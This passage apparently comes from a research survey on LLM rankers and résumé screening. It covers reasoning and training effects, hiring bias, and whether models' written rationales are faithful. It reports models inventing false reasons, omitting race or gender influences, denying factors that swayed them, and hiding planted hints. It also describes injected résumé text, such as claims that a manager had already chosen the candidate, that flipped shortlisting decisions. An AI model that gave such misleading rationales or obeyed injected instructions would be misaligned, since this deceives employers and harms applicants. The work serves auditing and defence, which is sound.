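ReasonRank's two rows show that most of the gain from reasoning appeared after reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, the version that reasoned scored 0.19 points higher than the one that didn't. Reinforcement learning then added 2.59 points to the version that reasoned and 0.64 to the other, which widened the gap to 2.14. In the nursing example, swapping B and C lowers the score by a little under 3 points, so a 2.14-point gain is like correcting that mistake in about three rankings out of four.

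REARANK's comparison is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off by giving the model an ordinary ranking prompt that it had not seen in training, and the unfamiliar prompt may account for part of the drop. Even so, REARANK without reasoning scored 68.2 on DL19 and DL20, compared with 65.5 for the original Qwen model, so some of what it learned didn't depend on writing out its reasoning. Rank-K's comparison has a similar weakness, since a model built to reason may be at a disadvantage when it has to answer directly.

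Asking a model to reason, without training it to, raised scores much less. When Zhang and colleagues gave the original Qwen model REARANK's reasoning prompt, its scores rose by 0.4 points on DL19 and DL20, 1.3 on BEIR and 0.4 on BRIGHT. When they turned on the built-in reasoning mode of Qwen3-32B, a general model, its scores changed by +0.6, −0.2 and +0.4. An off-the-shelf model that an employer asks for reasons is closer to these cases than to a ranker trained to reason.

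The averages also include some failures. On LeetCode programming problems, the search engine's original order scored 31.7, and ReasonRank 7B's reordering scored 23.2. On seven ordinary search sets from BEIR, ReasonRank 7B scored 54.4, while RankZephyr, an older listwise ranker of the same size that writes no reasoning, scored 54.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the BEIR queries are too simple to need much reasoning.

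Lu and colleagues, whose pointwise rankers did worse with reasoning, reported that in listwise ranking it helped on searches like those in the training data but carried over poorly to other kinds. REARANK was trained on web searches and still improved on BEIR and BRIGHT, so the disagreement may come from the training method. Training data also matters. When Liu and colleagues used only their web-search examples, ReasonRank's score fell from 35.7 to 30.1, a bigger drop than when they removed the reasoning.

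A ranker can also use written reasoning without writing out an order. In *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a reasoning trace about the question and the candidates, and a second model reads it. As a language model processes a token, it gives different weights, called attention, to the tokens before it. RE3RANK gives each candidate a continuous score based on the attention it receives from the trace. Across nine question-answering and memory benchmarks, the 4B version averaged 82.2, and ReasonRank 32B averaged 78.3.

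The runner-up, QRRanker, averaged 79.1 and writes no reasoning. It scores each candidate by the attention that the question directs to it. The comparison shows that a 4B ranker with no written reasons can outperform a 32B ranker that gives them. It doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the systems were trained differently and RE3RANK's training included questions from two of the test collections. RE3RANK's order also comes from attention and not from a written conclusion, so a reader could find that its trace supports B while its scores put C first.

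### Longer reasoning and larger budgets

The 2026 study *Stop Overthinking* found that longer reasoning did not make Rank-K more accurate on DL20. Accuracy stayed at about 64.2 as the average response grew from 835 to 5,131 tokens.

The researchers then trained Rank-K to give shorter responses. For each query, they sampled 16 responses, kept those that were shorter than average and at least as accurate as average, and used the shortest for training. With BM25 candidates, the new version used 37% fewer tokens, and its score fell from 52.5 to 52.3. With SPLADE-v3 candidates, it used 34% fewer tokens, and its score fell from 64.2 to 64.0.

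Much of the removed text was repetition. Rank-K often writes several draft rankings in one trace, and on DL20 about 21% of the drafts came after the last new one. After the training, this share fell to about 13%. In these repetitions, the model would generate text doubting its ranking, go over the candidates again and return to an order it had already written. A reviewer of such a trace might take the doubts as a sign of a close decision, although they led to no new ranking.

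Zhang and colleagues also found no clear link between length and accuracy when they ran REARANK 50 times on each of BRIGHT's biology questions. In their tests, the 235B Qwen3 model scored lower than the 32B one on BEIR (52.2 against 54.1), which they attributed to excessive second-guessing, but slightly higher on BRIGHT.

How much a model reasons matters more when the list is long or the model is weak. *Rerank Before You Reason* (Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2026) tested OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, which can reason at different levels of effort, by having them reorder the top 10, 20 or 50 documents for 830 difficult research questions. The original order scored 20.7.

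| Documents reordered | 20B, low effort | 20B, medium effort | 120B, low effort | 120B, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.3 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| 20 | 29.9 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 39.9 | 41.5 |

Medium reasoning effort scored higher than low effort in every pair, by 0.1 points for the large model with 10 documents and by 3.4 for the small model with 50. But the large model at low effort beat the small one at medium effort every time, and giving the large model 50 documents instead of 20 raised its score by more than 7 points. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin ran each setting only once. They also had no setting with reasoning switched off, so their results show how much extra reasoning helps but not how reasoning compares with none.

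For a hospital with hundreds of applicants, the number of candidates the model receives may matter most. If a keyword filter sends it only the first ten applications, the model can't select a good applicant the filter left out, however well it reasons about those ten.

### How training can reverse the effect

The largest change in accuracy comes from *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026). Xiaohongshu is a Chinese social media platform whose users search short posts called notes. The researchers trained a 32B model to grade each note from −1 (strongly irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The model graded notes one at a time (pointwise scoring), but the study separates the effects of two kinds of training on written reasoning.

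The model had to reason in three steps and give a grade after each. It first judged how well the note matched the query overall. It then applied the platform's own rules, which can cap the grade. For example, if a query compares several products and the note gives details of only one, the grade can be at most 1. Finally, it weighed the two results and gave a final grade.

| Training | Random queries | Rare queries |
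|---|---|---|
| 200,000 grades, no reasoning | 78.6 | 77.7 |
| 150,000 imitated traces | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| 500,000 imitated traces | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 150,000 traces, then reinforcement learning on final grades | 80.9 | 77.0 |
| 150,000 traces, then reinforcement learning on each step | 81.2 | 77.7 |

The figures are the percentage of notes that the model and human annotators graded the same. The model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 14 to 19 percentage points lower than the one trained only on the grades. Reinforcement learning with 50,000 further examples closed the gap, and the reasoning model then scored slightly higher on random queries.

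The best version used a form of reinforcement learning that treats the steps separately. Suppose the correct grade is 2 and the model gives 2, 1 and 1 in its three steps. Because the final grade is wrong, training penalises the second and third steps but leaves the first alone. If the final grade is right, training reinforces only the steps that gave the right grade. Training checks the grade at the end of each step, not whether the sentences before it are true.

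The result doesn't show that reasoning beats direct grading. Zeng and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning on the model that learned only grades, so the extra training may explain the reasoning model's lead. They also used a tenth of the random-query test set to choose the best version during reinforcement learning, which could slightly inflate the score on that set. On rare queries, the best reasoning model and the direct one scored almost the same.

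It does not overturn the pointwise findings either. Agreement with human grades measures classification, and in *Beyond Polarization*, reasoning models matched direct ones at classification after reinforcement learning, but not at ranking. On Xiaohongshu itself, the reasoning model only supplies training grades, and a small classifier that writes no reasons scores the notes users see.

For both ReasonRank and the Xiaohongshu model, training on another model's reasoning helped little or did harm, while rewarding correct results made the reasoning more useful. An organisation that buys a ranking system usually can't see which kind of training it had. Two systems could write equally good rationales even if writing them made one system's ranking more accurate and the other's less accurate.

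One drawback of reinforcement learning was that the model tended to keep reasoning by the old rules when Zeng and colleagues changed them in the prompt. If a hospital dropped a requirement from its job description, a ranker with this fault might still mark down applicants who lacked it.

### Résumés with a known better candidate

Because job applicants lack trusted grades, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés for *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. An LLM wrote a résumé with exactly the qualifications required in a real job advertisement, then made a weaker version by removing one to three of them, or a stronger one by adding one to three that the advertisement listed as preferred. One candidate counts as better if they have every relevant qualification the other has and at least one more.

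The researchers also made pairs with the same qualifications but different wording and different signs of race and gender. Nine models had to choose the first résumé, choose the second or abstain, and the correct response to an equal pair was to abstain. Most of the 186 advertisements were for technology companies, but a further set included ten for nurse practitioners. The results for six of the models on those jobs were:

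| Model | Chose the better candidate | Abstained although one was better | Abstained when the two were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 5% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 7% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 12% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 40% | 99% |

Llama 3.3 70B recognised nearly all the equal pairs, but mainly because it abstained so readily. Across the main set of jobs, most models' errors were also abstentions rather than choices of the weaker candidate. Models made the most errors when the candidates differed only slightly. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 chose correctly at least 98% of the time. When they differed by one, it did so 83% or 90% of the time, depending on which LLM had written the résumés. Applicants near a cutoff are likely to differ by about one qualification.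 The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and larger and newer ones generally did better, so current models may make fewer of these errors.

Some of the errors are debatable. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the candidate's "technical curiosity and passion", and six of nine models abstained. In another, one résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. But the advertisement accepted equivalent practical experience in place of a degree, so a careful recruiter might also have abstained.

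The failures on equally qualified pairs matter more for rationales. Castleman and colleagues read a selection of the models' justifications and found that some described two candidates as equally qualified, then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as better formatting when the formatting was alike. When awards or memberships signalled race and gender, models wrongly preferred a white man to an equally qualified candidate in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other three groups.

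An ordinary listwise ranking makes this problem harder to avoid because it must place every candidate above or below every other. If B and C are equally qualified, the model still has to rank one above the other, and if it must explain the ranking, it has to invent a difference between them. The prompt for Rank-K's training data allowed ties, partly to keep the model from spending too much effort on near-identical passages. A hospital could also allow ties, and have a person read both applications if two candidates tied for the last interview place.

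Castleman and colleagues did not test whether giving reasons affected accuracy, because all three versions of their prompt asked for one or two sentences of reasons before the choice. The closest evidence about people comes from Rastogi's pilot with short profiles, in which asking for a reason did not change accuracy.

Their résumé pairs would be well suited to such a test, which could run each pair with and without the request for reasons. About 1,200 unequal pairs should be enough to distinguish a difference of around three percentage points from chance. The test would need several wordings of each prompt, because wording alone can have a large effect. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased their instructions by hand, the rate at which Gemma 3 12B chose the better software engineer fell from 96% to 69%, although both prompts asked for a justification.

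## Influences on the ranking that the rationale leaves out

Castleman and colleagues found that some models invented a difference between equally qualified applicants. A rationale can also mislead by omitting something that affected the decision, even if everything in it is true. In tests on hiring, lending and university admissions, changing an applicant's apparent race or gender shifted acceptance rates by up to 12 percentage points, but the models rarely or never gave either as a reason.

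### How researchers find an omission

To find what a rationale leaves out, researchers run counterfactual tests on many applications, changing only one attribute in each. If the decisions shift consistently in one direction, the researchers check whether the rationales mention that attribute. The hospital in the nursing example could run every application once under the name Daniel and once under the name Danielle. If the Danielles got more interviews and no rationale mentioned gender, the rationales would be incomplete. (Whether the reasons they do give affected the choice needs a separate test.)

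Much of this work goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They biased prompts towards a particular answer, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option always came first. The models then chose that answer more often, and their written reasoning supported it without mentioning the pattern. On questions about social groups, the reasoning often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotype.

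Turpin and colleagues knew which influence to look for because they had added it to the prompts themselves, but an employer usually doesn't know which of the many details in a résumé might be affecting the model.

### An automated search for unmentioned factors

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a procedure that proposes the attributes as well as testing them. They applied it to seven models from 2025, which made yes-or-no decisions on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The models had to reason in writing before each decision. The procedure has five steps:

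1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. An LLM reads these 30 and lists attributes that might sway a biased reader. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions.
2. A second LLM writes two versions of each application for every attribute, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A third LLM discards attributes whose two versions differ in other ways. In hiring, this check removed 167 of 260 attributes.
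3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of responses, the procedure drops that attribute, since the model is already open about it.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 applications. The procedure looks at the pairs in which the decision flipped and drops the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of them.
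5. A statistical test measures whether the flips favour one version. The search stops early for attributes with very strong evidence or almost no prospect of reaching significance. For the rest, the sample doubles and the last two steps repeat.

The statistical test, called McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the decision flipped. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 pairs and 100 flip. In 70 of them the model accepts the woman and rejects the man, and in 30 it does the reverse. The woman's version then has an acceptance rate 4 percentage points higher, and the test statistic is:

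(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

If gender made no difference, the flips would split about evenly, and a result this lopsided would occur about once in 16,000 tests. A split of 55 to 45 gives a statistic of 1, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about one time in three. Testing many attributes makes it more likely that at least one will seem to matter by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of attributes. With 80 attributes, a result counts only if it would occur by chance less than once in 1,600 tests.

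To test the search, researchers instructed one model to favour certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly set aside all 40 open ones.

### Results in hiring, loans and admissions

The table shows the factors that raised acceptance rates without the models citing them in more than 30% of flipped cases.

| Task | Factor that raised acceptance | Models affected, of seven | Effect in percentage points |
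|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name, pronouns or other markers | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Signs that the applicant is Black | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish language skills | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
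| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

One of the loan applications came from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, and its rationale described the income as far too high for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud. When the text described him as African American, the model approved the loan, and its rationale described the income as strong. Each rationale looks sensible on its own because it relies on the income stated in the application. In cases where changing the stated ethnicity changed the decision, the model cited ethnicity 1.7% of the time.

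Only six of the 90 attributes that the procedure tested on GPT-4.1 in hiring were both influential and largely unmentioned. The procedure set aside 59 because the model's rationales cited them often enough, and another 25 had no significant effect. Large influences may be easier to find in rationales than small ones. In a follow-up test, fluent English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, and 79% of responses cited it. In loan decisions, it had a smaller effect and went largely unmentioned, so a factor that appears in rationales for one task may be missing from those for another.

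The procedure treats a factor as disclosed even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it, which is debatable. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and in loan decisions it sometimes described demographics as irrelevant. If race still affected the decision, such a rationale would be worse than one that left race out, because it would contain a false denial. The procedure still wouldn't count the attribute as an undisclosed influence, which makes the search conservative. The LLM that checks for mentions also makes it conservative, because it agreed with human annotators in 84% of cases and mostly erred by flagging mentions that they didn't.

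Some of the paired versions also differ in more than the intended attribute. In the published example for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a nice holiday, while the formal one wants a holiday with family. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared languages on 200 pairs per model, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models, while French and German changed it by at most 2.5 points. They suspect that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish suggests, although none of these effects passed the stricter threshold. The findings on gender are easier to trust because swapping a name and pronouns is less likely to change anything else.

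### Race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), who produced the hiring data in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, chose race and gender as the attributes to test. They found that the measured bias depends heavily on how realistic the prompt is. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less in four open models. Adding the name, location and culture description of a real company, Meta, widened the gap to 11 points in one of them. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models that answered only yes or no. Across the study, the gaps favoured Black and female applicants.

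Asking for reasoning before the answer made the racial gap disappear in the three commercial models. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, though this test used an older Claude model in place of one that rejected nearly everyone. Asking for written reasons can therefore reduce bias, but it did not prevent bias under the kind of selective instruction an employer with two interview places might give.

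Karvonen and Marks searched the biased models' justifications for words about race and gender and had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of either. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, which accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the applicant's apparent race or gender flipped the decision for 63 résumés, but none of the reasoning traces for those résumés mentioned either.

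In a further experiment, they changed the model's internal state instead of the résumé. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a particular direction in the space of possible activations. To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for invented scenarios about white people and about Black people, then took the difference, with some rescaling. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they shifted each activation v along the direction u to a neutral point b, halfway between the two groups:

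v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The product v · u gives the activation's position along the direction. If one group averages 3 and the other −1, then b is 1. Activations at 2.6 and −0.5 both move to 1, and the rest of each activation stays the same.

In the four open models, this edit reduced all the gaps to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. Its side effects were small. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit also reduced bias from college affiliations, such as membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. Deleting names from the résumés would not have removed those clues.

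The edit can be used to remove bias, but it also provides evidence about how the model reached its decisions. Changing the name in a résumé shows that the name matters but not why, since the effect might come from the name being unusual, for example, or being split into more tokens. The edit leaves the résumé unchanged and alters only the part of the model's internal state that tracks race or gender. If the gap then closes, that part must have contributed to the decision. Nothing in the written reasons indicated that the model had detected the applicant's race, let alone used it.

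Karvonen and Marks read the justifications of commercial models, whose activations they couldn't edit, and edited the activations of open models, so they didn't show in any single model that race influenced a decision internally while the reasoning trace left it out. The direction they found may also carry information correlated with race, such as social background.

### Comparing a rationale with measured weights

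Testing one attribute doesn't show how much it matters compared with legitimate ones such as experience. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated the weights of many attributes at once for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model used on a European freelance marketplace. They combined skills, daily rates, reputations and other attributes into 10,800 profiles of software developers and paired each with 16 project descriptions. The model scored all 172,800 pairs from 0 to 10. Because every attribute varied independently, a linear regression could estimate how many points each one added or removed on average.

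The comparison profile was a European man with a master's degree who fitted the project well. Relative to him, having too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no record on the platform by 1.2, having quite different skills by 0.7, and having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's by 0.06. Female and Arabic names changed the average score by 0.002 points or less. The sum of these weights accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores.

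Weights like these could be used to check a rationale. A freelancer with all three of the largest weaknesses would lose about 4.15 points. A justification that cited only experience and skills would cover 2.95 of those points and omit the platform record, the second-largest factor. The prompt limited each justification to two sentences, too few to cover every attribute, so a fair test would check only for the largest ones. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't run that test. In one justification they quote, the model wrote that a low daily rate may indicate limited experience, and the weights confirm that low rates reduced the score.

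The weights changed when the model ranked three profiles against each other. Skills became by far the most important factor, and names and education had a larger share of the total weight than in scoring. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that such details help the model distinguish between otherwise similar candidates. They call the analysis preliminary, and the ranking prompt they print is the same as the scoring prompt, so it is unclear what the model had to do. If the result holds, a hospital that found no bias in its pointwise scores would still have to test a listwise ranking.

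The direction of a bias can change too. The same model gave women significantly lower average scores than men for projects that involved writing web content, whereas every gender effect Arcuschin and colleagues reported favoured women. Their hiring task used a single job description, for software engineering. An employer hiring nurses can't assume that either result applies.

### When a name changes the rationale

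A person's name can affect the rationale even after the decision has been made. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models a finished decision about a job applicant, patient, borrower or defendant and asked them only to explain it. Each of 80 scenarios had two versions that differed in the person's name or another sign of identity. On average, explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians. The differences between white people and racial minorities were small and not significant.

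This evidence is weak. The comparison of Muslims and Christians uses only eight scenarios, and about one of the 25 comparisons reported together should look significant by chance. Veldanda's main finding, that all eight measures of the text differ significantly between groups, rests on a test of whether the size of the difference is above zero, regardless of which group scored higher. The size is above zero for almost any two texts that aren't identical. A better baseline would be the difference between explanations for two people from the same group.

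The design is still useful because it separates a name's effect on the reasons from its effect on the decision. If two nurses with the same record are both rejected and one gets a shorter list of reasons, that nurse has less to dispute. Veldanda told two models to ignore personal characteristics, but this didn't significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

### Planted hints and list positions

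More general tests of reasoning traces indicate how often models disclose an influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models.

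How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. They did so in 79.4% of cases when the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion and in 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given before. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three LLMs for unclear cases, put the figure for the professor's opinion at 97.3%. A trace that mentions the professor can pass a keyword search even if it then justifies the answer on other grounds. Auditors of hiring rationales would likewise have to choose between counting every mention of a factor and counting only admissions that it influenced the ranking.

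Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than readers of the trace. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. However, the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so many may have done that without explaining their choice.

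In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer and asked the model afterwards why it had answered that way. When a user's opinion had swayed a moral judgement, the explanations from two Qwen models mentioned that opinion in no more than 1% of cases. When a planted cue had changed the answer to an exam question, the smaller model mentioned the cue in 9% of cases and the larger one in 38%.

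A hint is a sentence in the prompt that names an answer, so a model can easily refer to it. A name on a résumé is a subtler influence, and Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender. Models may therefore disclose what influenced them less often in hiring than in studies that use hints.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to find causes that nobody had planted. They ran models 30 times on each of many prompts, most of them from real users, and had an LLM pick out unexpected behaviour. The LLM then edited the prompt in several ways to find the cause. One prompt asked for a short story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and wrote in its trace that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first in the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

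Picking two shows at random from 14 would include any given show about 4 times in 30, so the show's fame seems to have given it no advantage when it was listed last. This is one example from a small model, and the researchers don't say how common such cases are. But a listwise ranker also reads its candidates in some order, and the nurse whose application came first could get an interview for that reason, even though the rationale is about excellent experience.

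The researchers confirmed the cause by changing the prompt, but reading the model's activations was a poor substitute. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. None helped a stronger model predict which edits to a prompt would change the behaviour. The descriptions usually included both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The earlier experiments that edited race and gender were more informative because they changed the activations and measured the effect on decisions.

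### Whether a small average effect decided any one case

The effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected averaged 3.4 percentage points. If C, the rejected nurse, complained that the rationale omitted gender, the hospital could reply that such a small effect might not have decided C's case, so C's rationale might be complete.

The data partly support this reply. The decision flipped in 5% to 20% of pairs, far more than a net effect of 3.4 points requires. The models also gave only one response to each version, with a setting that makes their output partly random, so many of the flips may have been chance. In the earlier example, 70 flips favoured the woman and 30 favoured the man. If chance flips split evenly and gender only ever helped women, about 60 of the 100 flips were chance and 40 were due to gender, but nobody could tell which 40.

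The same average can also describe very different situations. A 4-point effect could mean that being a woman raises every applicant's chance of an interview from 50% to 54%, or that gender decides the outcome for 40 applicants in 1,000 and makes no difference to the others. Every rationale omits a minor factor in the first situation, while in the second, 40 rationales omit the deciding factor and the other 960 omit nothing relevant about gender. If an attribute helps some applicants and harms others, its average effect can even be zero although it decides many cases, and the automated search would miss it.

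The reply may be a fair defence of one rationale, but not of the hospital's system, because in either situation about 40 more women than men get an interview for every 1,000 pairs of applications. A reviewer could read every rationale without discovering this gap.

The hospital can also investigate C's case by repeating the decision many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the list of shows. If the model selects C in 27 of 30 runs under a woman's name and in 5 of 30 under a man's, gender was decisive for C, whatever the average is. Smaller effects take more runs to detect, and reliably distinguishing a 54% chance from a 50% chance would take about 2,450 runs of each version. But if C's chance of an interview was anywhere near 50%, the model could easily have reached the opposite decision on another run, and omitting this from the rationale is more serious than omitting gender.

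## Whether the stated reasons are true and whether they affect the choice

A rationale that omits nothing important can still give reasons that are false or that didn't affect the ranking. Suppose the hospital's model ranks C below B and writes that C's application shows no intensive-care experience. That reason is false if the application mentions six months in intensive care. If it is true, it still didn't affect the ranking if C would have stayed below B even with the experience. Anyone who has the application can check whether the reason is true, but checking whether it affected the ranking requires running the model again. In the most direct test of both, about a third of the reasons that said something was missing were false, and supplying the missing fact changed the model's choice only a little more often than adding irrelevant text did.

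### Checking a reason against the application

Rastogi had small open models choose among short profiles of films and people, and examined cases where a model said a rejected candidate's profile lacked something specific. In about 32% of these rejections, the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. The share was almost the same whether the prompt asked for a rejection (31.8%) or the model offered one unasked (31.6%). Asking for rejections made them far more common, but it did not make the choices more accurate or the rejections more likely to be true.

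These errors are easy to catch without access to the model. Rastogi found them with simple text-matching rules, and a clerk at the hospital could do the same by searching C's application for "intensive care". The rules also make some mistakes. One matched "studied" followed by a year as a date of death, because "studied" contains "died". A vaguer reason, such as "limited leadership potential", cannot be checked this way because it contains no specific fact to look up.

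Models also credit candidates with qualifications they don't have. Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from résumés and had four models mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. Each model detected between 26% and 87% of the removals, although all four reliably detected added preferred qualifications. These mistakes are less likely to be discovered because the applicant who benefits has no reason to complain. If the model wrongly credits B with a certificate, C may lose an interview place even though everything in C's rationale is true.

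Roy and colleagues also examined how tampering with the decision affects the stated reasons. In some tests, a user without permission told the model to shortlist or reject an applicant. In others, the résumé contained text addressed to the model, such as a claim that a manager had already selected the candidate and an instruction to count every qualification as met. The researchers compared the results with the model's ordinary assessment of the same résumé in 2,191 cases where the ordinary decision was not the one the attacker wanted. The decision changed to the one the attacker wanted in 93 cases, and all 93 justifications had a new problem. Of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same, 8 had a new problem in the justification.

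Sometimes the model marked an unmet requirement as met, so that the reasons fitted the new decision. In another example, it rejected an applicant and then gave reasons for shortlisting them. A rate of 100% is almost inevitable here, because the rules allowed shortlisting only if the applicant met every mandatory requirement. If an attack reverses the decision on an unchanged résumé, the justification must either misreport the qualifications or contradict the decision. The low rate for unchanged decisions counts only new problems, so it leaves out errors already in the ordinary assessment, such as the model's failure to notice that qualifications had been removed.

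A true reason can also miss what distinguishes the candidates. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven LLM judges chose between a sound answer and one with a planted error, and gave a brief rationale. When a judge chose correctly, another model assessed whether the rationale identified the relevant error or point of comparison rather than merely restating the verdict. On 245 of the harder items, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales met this standard, compared with 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Some of Flash's correct choices may have been lucky, since guessing between two answers succeeds half the time. An employer that checked only whether the better candidate won would not notice this difference between the two models.

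### Supplying the fact that the model called missing

If a model rejects a candidate because the profile lacks a certain fact, adding that fact should make the model more likely to choose the candidate. Rastogi built a test on this idea. One question is which of two films, *The Hole* (1960) or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B receives short profiles of six films and picks *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it ruled out, it names *The Hole in the Wall* (1921) and gives as its reason that the profile does not mention the director's death.

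Rastogi then asks the question again in a fresh prompt, adding either a relevant or an irrelevant sentence to one film's profile. The relevant sentence, taken from another film's profile with the title changed, gives 2010 as the year the director died. It is false for *The Hole in the Wall*, but it doesn't need to be true, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile omitted this fact. The irrelevant sentence is about as long and describes the film as a season of Chilean football. Rastogi adds each sentence once to the profile of the rejected film and once to that of *The Subterraneans*, which the model had not mentioned.

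| Sentence added | Profile edited | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| Irrelevant | *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Director's death | *The Subterraneans* (not mentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| Irrelevant | *The Subterraneans* (not mentioned) | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

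The choice changes only when the relevant sentence is added to the rejected film's profile, and the model then cites that sentence as its reason. The stated reason therefore affected the choice in this case, but it was a poor reason because it led the model away from *Nootrukku Nooru*, the only one of the six films named in the question and so the only sensible choice.

To run the same test, the hospital would add intensive-care experience to C's application and rerun the model, then rerun it with a sentence about C's journey to work added instead. It would then repeat both edits on the application of a candidate for whom the model had generated no criticism.

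### A small effect of the fact and a clear effect of its location

Rastogi ran the test on 1,264 items. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) chose among four candidates in one set of items and six in another. Three other models, all based on Qwen, did a set with four candidates. With randomness switched off, the models made the same choice every time the unedited question was repeated, so any change in their choice came from the edit.

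The table compares pairs of edits. "25 to 7" means that in 25 items only the edit named first moved the choice to the edited candidate, and in 7 only the other edit did. The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | Four candidates | Four candidates, other models | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.15) |
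| Named fact or irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.24) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.25) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Named fact, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 (p = 0.24) | 15 to 18 (p = 1) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (p = 0.35) | 11 to 9 (p = 1) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The main result is the 25 to 7 imbalance in the first row, an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). An imbalance this large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tests (p = 0.0021). Because the study made twelve comparisons, Rastogi applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on. This p-value was the third smallest, so multiplying it by 10 gives 0.021. The result also remained significant before correction when any one of the three models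 was left out.

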